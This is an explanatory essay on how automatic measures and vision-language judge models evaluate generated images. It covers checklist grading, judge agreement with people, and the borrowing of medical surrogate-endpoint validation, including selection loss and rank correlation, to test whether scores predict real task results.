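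VQAScore uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to a single question, such as "Does this image show three red cups left of a blue plate?" This question contains the whole prompt, whereas a language model that writes separate questions can leave parts of the prompt out. But a low score doesn't show whether the count, the colours or the position was wrong.

Kamath and colleagues combined the two methods in Soft-TIFA, which asks one question for each object, attribute, count or relation and averages the probabilities the model gives to the correct answers. If the model gives 0.95 for five of the six parts of the cup prompt and 0.05 for the count, the ordinary average is 0.80. The geometric mean, which is the sixth root of the product of the six probabilities, is 0.58, so it penalises the wrong count more heavily.

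In a test on GenEval 2's prompts, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA scored a correct image higher than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But a score of 0.58 is still high for an image with the wrong number of cups. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Soft-TIFA's average was 44.6%, while people judged only 31.0% of the model's images completely correct.

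### Grading against a written checklist

A checklist judge receives the image, usually the prompt, and a list of requirements that can go beyond the prompt. It returns a verdict on each requirement, often with a reason. The table compares the methods on an image that has two red cups instead of three but is otherwise correct.

| Method | What goes in with the image | What comes out | Errors that can pass |
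|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | The prompt | One similarity number | Wrong counts, swapped colours or sides |
| GenEval | Required objects, counts, colours and positions | Fail, two cups found | Badly drawn cups |
| TIFA | Six questions | 0.83 | Anything without a question |
| VQAScore | One question containing the prompt | A probability of "Yes" | Small errors in a mostly correct image |
| Checklist judge | Written requirements | A verdict on each, with reasons | Unlisted requirements and misread details |

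The checklist can account for an image's purpose because someone can write it for a particular user and task. A worksheet that teaches children to count needs three whole cups with clear gaps between them. A crockery catalogue needs the right shade of red and the right shape of handle, and the cups may overlap. CLIPScore and preference models would give an image the same score for both uses because the prompt is the same. A separate checklist for each use could correctly pass the image for the catalogue and fail it for the worksheet.

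Developers can also ask about one quality at a time. In the score that Zhang and colleagues propose, the judge model rates a named quality, such as realism, as bad, medium or good, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The program averages these values, weighted by the model's probabilities, then multiplies the average by the highest probability to account for uncertainty. The multiplication can put images in the wrong order. An image rated medium with probability 1 scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An image rated medium or good with probability 0.5 each scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, although it is at least as good under either rating.

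### Requirements nobody wrote down

The teacher's prompt did not say which way glucose moves, and the reversed arrow would pass a checklist that also left this out. Whoever writes the checklist item for the arrow's direction needs to know both the subject and how the students will use the diagram.

Having a model write the checklist saves work but doesn't supply a purpose that is missing from the prompt. Abdoli and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Pro write the requirements and a Gemini model apply them, so that no model graded against its own list. GPT-5.4-Pro based the positive requirements on the prompt, so they couldn't cover a need that the client had left out.

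### Fatal and trivial faults

If every item counts equally, an image can lose as much for an untidy background as for a reversed arrow. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) reports both the share of requirements met and the share of images that meet all of them. The two can differ widely. On Kamath and colleagues' harder prompts, human checkers found that Qwen-Image got 85.3% of the individual parts right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

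Averaging can give an image with a serious fault a higher score than an image without one. The judge that Li and colleagues trained rates up to 56 aspects of an image as "fail", "pass" or "excel", worth 0, 60 and 100 points, and the program takes unweighted averages. An image that fails one of three aspects in a group and excels at the other two averages 67, while an image that passes all three averages 60. An anatomy publisher would want the second image if the first showed the wrong number of bones in the hand.

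Weighted requirements, like those of Abdoli and colleagues, still let an image make up for missing a ten-point item by meeting two five-point ones. VIEScore, as *InstructionCrafter* (2026) describes it, takes the lowest of several scores instead of the average, so marks of 9, 9 and 2 give a final score of 2. Good marks then can't offset a fatal fault, but a trivial fault can decide the result if it has its own score. The person who writes the checklist therefore has to mark which items make an image unusable if it fails any one of them.

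### Details that models misread

Even a complete checklist with sensible weights depends on the model reading the image correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, the same five models averaged 86%.

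Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. The cup prompt depends on both position and counting. In 173 of 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A model making this kind of error would accept two cups as three.

More reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistent success rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Asking the same model several times is only a partial remedy, because on average about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

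A judge would probably misread ordinary images less often than the models tested by Kelly and colleagues did, because the study used questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The tested models also answered questions instead of grading generated images. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the causes of the errors, although a second model gave the same cause in 84% of cases.

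Models can also report how a subject usually looks instead of what the image shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models correctly answered every question about ordinary pictures of subjects such as animals and logos, but averaged 17% accuracy on altered versions. These models are older than the ones Kelly and colleagues tested, but 8% of the wrong answers in their newer study also came from solving a familiar puzzle instead of the one shown or from accepting a false premise. This could be a serious weakness in a judge of generated images, because a common fault in them is an extra finger on an otherwise ordinary hand.

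### How often judges agree with people

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, tested judges on pairs of images in which one was better for a reason people had checked. Commercial vision-language models generally did best. Small scoring models, including CLIP and preference models, beat open vision-language models on prompt adherence and image quality, but the vision-language models were more accurate on safety and bias.

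In an earlier version, by Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o picked the better image in 97.6% of pairs where the worse one was blurred or distorted, but in only 61.5% of pairs that differed in prompt adherence. A judge's accuracy on one kind of fault is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

Newer judges agree with people on most individual checklist items. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests images made from several reference pictures, five annotators made 5,924 yes-or-no decisions about 800 images. Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao-1.8 each matched the majority about 85% of the time, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B did so 80% of the time. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) found 85.4% to 88.4% agreement for four judges on a similar task.

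An agreement rate of 85% is less impressive if most answers are "yes", because a judge that always answered "yes" would also agree often. If an image has ten requirements and the judge's errors are independent, the same rate means it would judge all ten correctly for only about 20% of images.

Averaging over many images makes judges look more reliable. The judge that Li and colleagues trained on more than 130,000 expert-rated examples ranked 18 generators much as senior experts did, with correlations of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. At a correlation of 0.92, the judge's rank for a generator typically differs from the experts' rank by about two places. The correlation is good evidence that the judge can tell strong generators from weak ones, but it doesn't show how often the judge is right about a single image.

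For single images, *VIF-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.78 between GPT-5's scores and human ratings, close to the 0.80 between human raters. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 for Gemini-3-Flash, but agreement was weaker on images that depend on correct lettering and fine layout, as posters and wiring diagrams do.

The newest comparison, in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), found much lower agreement on a subtler question. People and three judge models decided which image in each of 60 pairs expressed a given value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

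| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.30 |
| Judge models with one another | 0.55 |
| Best judge model with the human majority | 0.30 |
| Other two judge models with the human majority | 0.12 to 0.14 |

The human majority called the images about the same in 30 pairs, but the judges' majority did so in only 5. When people chose an image, the judges' majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The judges agreed partly because they all rarely called ties, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they are right. When the researchers' method recorded only whether a value was present, it reached a κ of 0.65 with human reviewers. Judge models may therefore handle yes-or-no items better than questions about degree.

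### Wording, scale and order

A judge's accuracy on the same images can change with the scale it uses to answer. Chen, Du and colleagues asked judges to rate prompt adherence on different scales. The open model InternVL was 75.8% accurate on a scale from 0 to 10 and 35.3% accurate on one from 0 to 100. It was 73.3% accurate with five verbal grades, such as "poor" and "good", but 18.9% accurate with ten. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, from 56.3% to 63.9% across all six scales.

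The order of the images also affected accuracy. InternVL was 75.8% accurate when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Its average over both orders was about 55%, little better than guessing. Another open model, Qwen-VL-Chat, had the opposite bias. Evaluators can easily test for this by showing the model every pair in both orders, and they can count a pair as a tie if the model's choice changes.

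These results are about images but date from 2024, and the more recent evidence on irrelevant context comes from text. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested 13 vision-language models on labeling written items, some with a picture attached, and reports that irrelevant context made the labels less stable without informing them. A model grading images may react differently to irrelevant text in its instructions, but a user who rewrites a checklist would be wise to regrade some old images and check whether the grades change.

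### Favour towards related models

Most of the evidence that judges favour their own output comes from text. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own writing higher scores than its quality explained, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B gave its own writing lower scores than its quality explained. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every vision-language model it tested, but those models were also judging text.

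Other text studies disagree. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges had no detectable preference for text from their own model, and cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. Some apparent favouritism is deserved, because a strong model's answers are often correct.

These findings may not carry over to images. One explanation for the bias in text is that judges give higher scores to predictable wording, whoever wrote it, and a picture has no wording. However, a judge and an image generator from the same company may share training data, and therefore mistakes. In one small check on images, *Vision Language Models are Biased* found that GPT models were not substantially better at reading altered pictures that GPT-4o had generated. The check did not test whether the models score those pictures generously.

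There is better evidence that unrelated judges share a tendency to be lenient. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model picked the best of 16 generated images, and other models then graded the pick. Judges from two different families both graded the picked images more generously than people did. For the second judge, the error was clear in only one of two checks, where it was 5.8 percentage points. Using a judge from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent assessment, particularly when a similar model has already selected the images.

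### Judges that reason before scoring

Developers can train a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a mark, but collecting expert explanations for it to imitate is expensive. Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Eval-R1*, needed only the marks. For each image, the model writes several explanations, each ending in a score. Training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, using group relative policy optimisation, the method that Wang and colleagues used on image generators. The reward for a score s, when people gave the image s*, is

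R = 1 − 2|s − s*| / (highest mark − lowest mark).

If people rated an image 7 out of 10, the model gets a reward of 0.8 for answering 8 and 0.2 for answering 3. A right-or-wrong reward would be 0 for both, so the model couldn't learn that 8 was the better answer.

Ma, Lan and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people more than earlier open judges and judges based on GPT-4o do. One of their three tests used a criterion not in the training data, which suggests that users can change the criteria without retraining the model. They also report more accurate explanations, but the reward depends only on the final score, so a wrong explanation that leads to the right score earns full reward.

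The small gains on Kelly and colleagues' vision tasks suggest that reasoning also can't correct a detail the model misread at the start. The model's answer doesn't always follow from its explanation, either. In 42 of that study's 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different one.

### The case for using judges

Using a model as a judge is much cheaper than measuring directly how images perform in use. A developer can grade thousands of images overnight with a model, which would be impossible with radiologists or paying clients. Soft-TIFA runs on an open model with 8 billion parameters, so researchers don't need to pay for a commercial one.

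A judge's reasons also make its mistakes easier to find. If it fails the cup image because "only two cups are visible", a person can quickly check that against the image, whereas a CLIPScore of 0.31 comes with no reason to check. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) uses judges in this way to identify specific failures, such as wrong counts and colours. A developer can then work on counting instead of trying to raise an overall score.

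For judging fitness for purpose, the most important feature of a checklist is that people can rewrite it. Adapting a preference model to a new use requires new human choices and more training, but a teacher can add "glucose moves from the blood into the cell" to a checklist in a few seconds. The inverse quiz and ServImage's payment predictor apply vision-language models to even more specific purposes. A checklist still contains only what its writer believes the task requires, and the writer can be wrong about what helps the user.

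Judges can also improve when developers replace the model behind them. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three successive Qwen models. Each model's scores agreed well with human judgments on generators that predated it and less well on later ones, so a newer judge can correct some of the drift. The improvement isn't automatic, though. Commercial models can also change or disappear without the evaluator's consent, so Kamath and colleagues recommend open models. An evaluator who switches judges should regrade the old images, because otherwise a higher score might come from the new judge rather than a better generator.

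## How to test an automatic measure against a purpose

An automatic measure is useful for a purpose if it predicts a result that would be expensive to observe directly, such as how many lesions a radiologist finds. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as survival, can take years to observe.

### Stand-ins for outcomes in medical trials

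A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that replaces such an outcome in a trial, as blood pressure can replace the number of strokes. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main measure, depending on the field and the definition.

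A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes two trials in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that fluoride treatment for osteoporosis made bones denser, yet patients had more fractures.

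In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes. A test for any difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, listed in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis. With two generators in place of two treatments, they become:

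1. One generator gives better task results than the other.
2. It also gets better scores.
3. Scores and task results are correlated.
4. Among images with the same score, it makes no difference to the task result which generator made them.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose that, among diagrams scoring 7 out of 10, electricians wire a circuit correctly from 80% of generator A's but only 50% of generator B's. The score then leaves out something about B's diagrams that matters to electricians. Jensen and colleagues' liver scans showed a similar mismatch between quality ratings and lesions found.

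*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The usual check can also be too easy to pass. Researchers test whether a difference stops being statistically significant once they account for the surrogate, and a small study may find no significant difference because it has too little data.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the theory to developers who want to release changes to an AI product without testing them on users, and proves that Prentice's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Suppose that task results depend only on the score within each comparison of an old and a new generator, but that higher scores go with better results in half of the comparisons and with worse results in the other half. The fourth condition would hold in every comparison, but a higher score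 for the next generator would not show whether it is an improvement. Developers need evidence from many past changes that the change in score predicted the change in results, which Schultzberg calls trial-level surrogacy.

Evidence for a measure applies only to situations similar to those in which it was tested. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* notes that a surrogate is useful only for a stated outcome, class of treatment and population. For generated images, these correspond to the task result, the kind of generator, and the observers and cases.

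### Other kinds of validity

Social scientists distinguish several kinds of validity, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) recommends the same distinctions for generative AI. Four of them apply to a checklist for the teacher's insulin diagram:

- **Content validity:** the checklist covers everything that matters, including which way the glucose moves.
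- **Convergent validity:** its scores agree with other measures of correctness.
- **Discriminant validity:** its scores don't depend on irrelevant qualities, such as an attractive style.
- **Predictive validity:** students learn more from diagrams with higher scores.

*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for measures of prompt adherence and tests CLIPScore and three question-based measures, including TIFA, against them. None met all the criteria. The question-based measures probably also benefited from shortcuts, such as a model's tendency to answer "yes".

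In *Can AI Draw Science?*, Chen had two judge models grade 46 scientific figures, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63. Chen warns against treating the scores as calibrated until experts have also rated the figures. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes validity as an argument built from several kinds of evidence rather than a list of separate tests to pass. Predictive validity is indispensable for a measure meant to replace a task result, and the other kinds of evidence help explain when a prediction might fail.

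### The steps of a validation

A developer can test a measure in five steps:

1. Name the task, the observer and the cost of each kind of error.
2. Collect real task results for a sample of images.
3. Compare the measure with those results, both for single images and for whole generators.
4. Repeat the comparison with generators and cases that played no part in designing the measure.
5. Repeat it again with images that someone has selected or trained a generator to produce because they score well.

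The costs of the two kinds of error determine how accurate the measure has to be. Suppose a publisher loses £2,000 for every wrong diagram it prints and £20 for every correct one it rejects and has redrawn. Printing a diagram is worthwhile only if the chance that it is correct exceeds 2,000/2,020, or about 99%. If both errors cost the same, as they might for a mood board, any chance above 50% is enough.

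The sample in step 2 should include images with low scores, because otherwise the developer can't find out how many good images the measure rejects. It also has to be large enough to detect a difference between generators. If students learn the right answer from 70% of one generator's diagrams and 60% of another's, a test with 100 diagrams from each has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference. With 400 from each, the margin is about 7 points.

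### What a rank correlation can show

Researchers often summarise step 3 with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's rank by the measure and its rank by task result. With six generators, there are 720 possible orders. If the measure had no relation to the task, 24 of them, or 3.3%, would give a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction. The next possible value is 0.83, and 5.8% of the orders would give a correlation at least that strong. A correlation between six generators therefore has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

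Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, show how unstable smaller correlations can be. They used six generators to make extra training images for an object detector, then compared dozens of measures with the detector's accuracy on real photographs. For pictures of potted plants, one measure of overfitting had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.77 when there were a quarter as many generated images as real ones, and +0.77 when there were half as many. With six generators, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 10% of the time.

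Even a significant correlation may come mostly from easy comparisons. Suppose a measure ranks 12 generators and puts the worst eight in the correct order but the best four in reverse order. Its rank correlation is still 0.93. The measure would help someone avoid poor generators, but anyone who chose its top-ranked generator would get the fourth best.

In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) found a correlation that depended heavily on one group of images. They compared 12 measures with published training results for 21 sets of synthetic images in seven groups, such as aerial photographs and images of the bowel. LoFTR, which finds matching points in a synthetic and a real image, had a correlation of 0.55 with the results, but this fell to 0.16 without the group showing industrial metal objects. A version of LoFTR had a correlation of 0.68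 between the averages of the seven groups but only 0.24 within them. Someone choosing between two sets of aerial images needs the correlation within groups. Schultzberg constructed an extreme case in which the correlation was zero within each of two groups, but pooling them gave a squared correlation of 0.81.

Noise in the data lowers the correlation, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that the measure is bad. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true squared correlation is 0.6. In the measured data, 80% of the variation in score changes and 50% of the variation in results is real. The rest is noise, so the observed squared correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24.

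However, more precise data doesn't fix a measure of the wrong thing. Schultzberg tested a judge model on 183 past experiments with news headlines. The judge rated how informative each headline was, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the squared correlation between the two was only 0.023, even after correction for noise.

### Single images and whole generators

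*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of text generation, distinguishes two ways to calculate agreement. System-level correlation compares the average scores of generators. Sample-level correlation compares the outputs of different generators for the same prompt, then averages the result over all prompts.

A measure's correlation with quality can differ greatly between single images and generator averages. Suppose the average quality of generators varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a measure tracks those averages perfectly. Within each generator, quality and score both vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 3, but independently of each other. The correlation is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, for single images and 1/(1 + 0.009), or 0.99, for averages over 1,000 images. A developer could use this measure to choose a generator, but it would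 be little help to an art director choosing a picture.

A score can agree closely with task results on single images and still favor the worse generator. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example that also applies to images. Suppose easy prompts add 20 points to both the score and the task result, whichever generator is used. Switching from generator A to generator B raises the score by 1 point but lowers the task result by 1 point. If half the prompts are easy, half the images come from each generator, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and result is 0.985. Yet anyone who follows the score will choose the worse generator every time. Comparing the two generators' images from the same prompts would expose the problem.

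### Selection loss

If the purpose of a measure is to choose a generator, a direct way to test it is to calculate how much the choice costs. Selection loss is the task performance given up by choosing the generator that the measure ranks first:

L = max F(g) − F(ĝ).

F(g) is the expected task result with images from generator g, the maximum is over all the generators compared, and ĝ is the generator the measure ranks first. Marian and colleagues call this quantity regret.

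In the following invented example, a developer wants images for training a pedestrian detector.

| Generator | Rank by measure 1 | Rank by measure 2 | Pedestrians found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 4 | 68 |
| V | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| W | 3 | 5 | 66 |
| X | 4 | 2 | 55 |
| Y | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 30 |

Measure 1 swaps the top two generators but ranks the rest correctly, so its rank correlation with the task results is 0.94, which is significant. But a developer who follows it will choose U, and the selection loss is 80 − 68 = 12 pedestrians in every 100. Measure 2 has a correlation of only 0.54, which is not significant, but its selection loss is zero because it ranks the best generator first.

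Measure 1 is still much better than choosing a generator at random, which would lose 23 pedestrians on average. Measure 2's success is weak evidence in its favour, because a random choice would also be right one time in six. The developer should calculate the loss over several tasks or sets of cases before relying on either measure.

Marian and colleagues did this with three amounts of generated data. The table shows some of their results for detectors trained from scratch and detectors already trained on other photographs. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, and a Kendall's τ of 1 means that the measure and the detector's accuracy gave the same ranking.

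| Images and detector | Average τ | Best generator chosen | Average selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plants, from scratch | 0.42 | 3 of 3 times | 0.0000 |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 0.47 | 1 of 3 times | 0.0079 |
| Traffic signs, already trained | 0.47 | 1 of 3 times | 0.0001 |

The measure with the lowest τ led to the best choices. The two traffic-sign rows have the same τ, but the loss was far larger for the detector trained from scratch. That loss, 0.0079, is more than half of the largest improvement from generated images, 0.0137. For the other detector, the generators hardly differed, so almost any choice would have been fine. These losses are probably underestimates, because each row shows the measure that did best on the same data.

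### New generators and optimised images

A measure can fit the cases used to design it and fail on others. Bartkowiak and colleagues combined a score for appearance with a count of matching points, using three adjustable weights. When they chose the weights using three sets of images, the combined score's typical correlation with training results was 1.00 for those three sets and 0.61 for the remaining 18. When they used ten sets, the typical correlation on the rest rose to 0.76.

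A new generator can also change a judge model's accuracy. In another of Schultzberg's examples, an upgrade raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly passes 90% of the good outputs from the old version but only 87% from the new one, and it wrongly passes 5% of the bad outputs from both. It therefore passes 58.55% of the old outputs and 58.30% of the new ones, so the upgrade appears to have made the outputs worse. Grading more outputs would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

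In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a way to check whether a judge's scores still predict results for a new system. They use a small set of expensive labels to learn what result each score predicts. They then collect a few more labels for each new system and test whether the average difference between actual and predicted results is zero. Suppose the scores predict that 70% of a new generator's diagrams will work, but only 26 of 50 do. The shortfall is 18 percentage points, about two and a half times its standard error, so the old predictions probably don't apply to this generator. In their experiment with text, the check showed that judge scores had overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful system.

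Developers should repeat the check on images that they have selected or optimised for high scores, because over-optimisation can break a relationship between score and suitability that held for ordinary images. In an extreme case, described in *What FID Hides*, Chen optimised noise images until their FID was better than that of real photographs.

Developers also have to keep checking the measure after they start relying on it. If they accept every high-scoring image without testing it, they stop collecting the results that would show whether high scores still identify suitable images. Schultzberg recommends testing a random share of the accepted cases and, if necessary, of the rejected ones.

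### The cost of testing every purpose

The main objection to this kind of testing is that it is too expensive. Testing 20 generators on 30 tasks, with 200 results for each combination at £5 per result, would cost £600,000, and new generators appear all the time.

Developers can reduce testing by using an easily computed score only as a first filter. In the invented table, a developer who used measure 1 to pick two generators and then tested both would find the best of the six with a third of the testing. But a filter can remove the best option. An FID limit of 30, like the one in the medical physicists' competition, would have excluded HAM and VQ-VAE-2 from Ravuri and Vinyals' experiment, although both made better training data than the GAN did. Testing a few randomly chosen rejected generators would show whether this is happening.

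Developers who use a score as a filter may also be able to decide on fewer changes than they hope. In Schultzberg's example with a true squared correlation of 0.6, a developer accepts a change only if the risk that it doesn't help is at most 10%, and rejects it only if the chance that it helps is at most 10%. The developer can decide on only 20% of changes from the score, and the other 80% still need a real test.

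Another reply is to calculate several statistics chosen for the field. *Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) proposes four for training data. Two measure how closely generated examples resemble real ones, and two measure how well a classifier learns from them. One of these, utility, divides the improvement from adding generated examples by the improvement from adding the same number of real ones. If accuracy rises from 70% to 74% with more real images but only to 71% with generated ones, utility is 1/4. When the researchers replaced more of the generated examples with copies of the training data, local similarity to real data rose but the improvement from adding the resulting set fell, so a developer who looked only at similarity would have preferred the copies.

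Field-specific statistics need validation too. Marian and colleagues compared the share of small or hidden objects in generated images with the share in real ones. For detectors trained from scratch, a larger difference was associated with lower accuracy on potted plants but higher accuracy on pedestrians.

Developers could also use one validated measure for several related tasks. Bartkowiak and colleagues tested this by setting the weights of their combined measure on some groups of images and applying it to the others. When they set the weights on five groups, the typical correlation on the remaining two was 0.84. But they also tried splits with as few as two groups for setting the weights, and 19% of all the splits gave a negative correlation. They conclude that a final test on the real task is still necessary. Even prompt adherence may be too broad for one measure. *Evaluating the Evaluators*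 (2025) found that the measure closest to human ratings changed with the kind of prompt, such as whether it described colours or relations between objects.

Calibrating a cheap judge against a small number of expensive labels can reduce the cost further. Landesberg and Narayan compared five text systems this way, using expensive labels for only 5% of the cases. They ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Their expensive labels came from GPT-5, though, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can stand in for a better judge, but doesn't show that it can stand in for results in use.

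The objection is right that nobody can test every generator for every purpose, but these replies all depend on having some real results. Manyara and colleagues advise medical researchers who use a surrogate to consider collecting the true outcome as well, even when the trial is too small to settle the question. The extra data help to validate the surrogate and may reveal harm. Many users of generated images could do the same with little extra work. Clients already accept or reject designs, and students already answer questions about diagrams, so a developer who records those results alongside the scores can build a validation sample from ordinary work.
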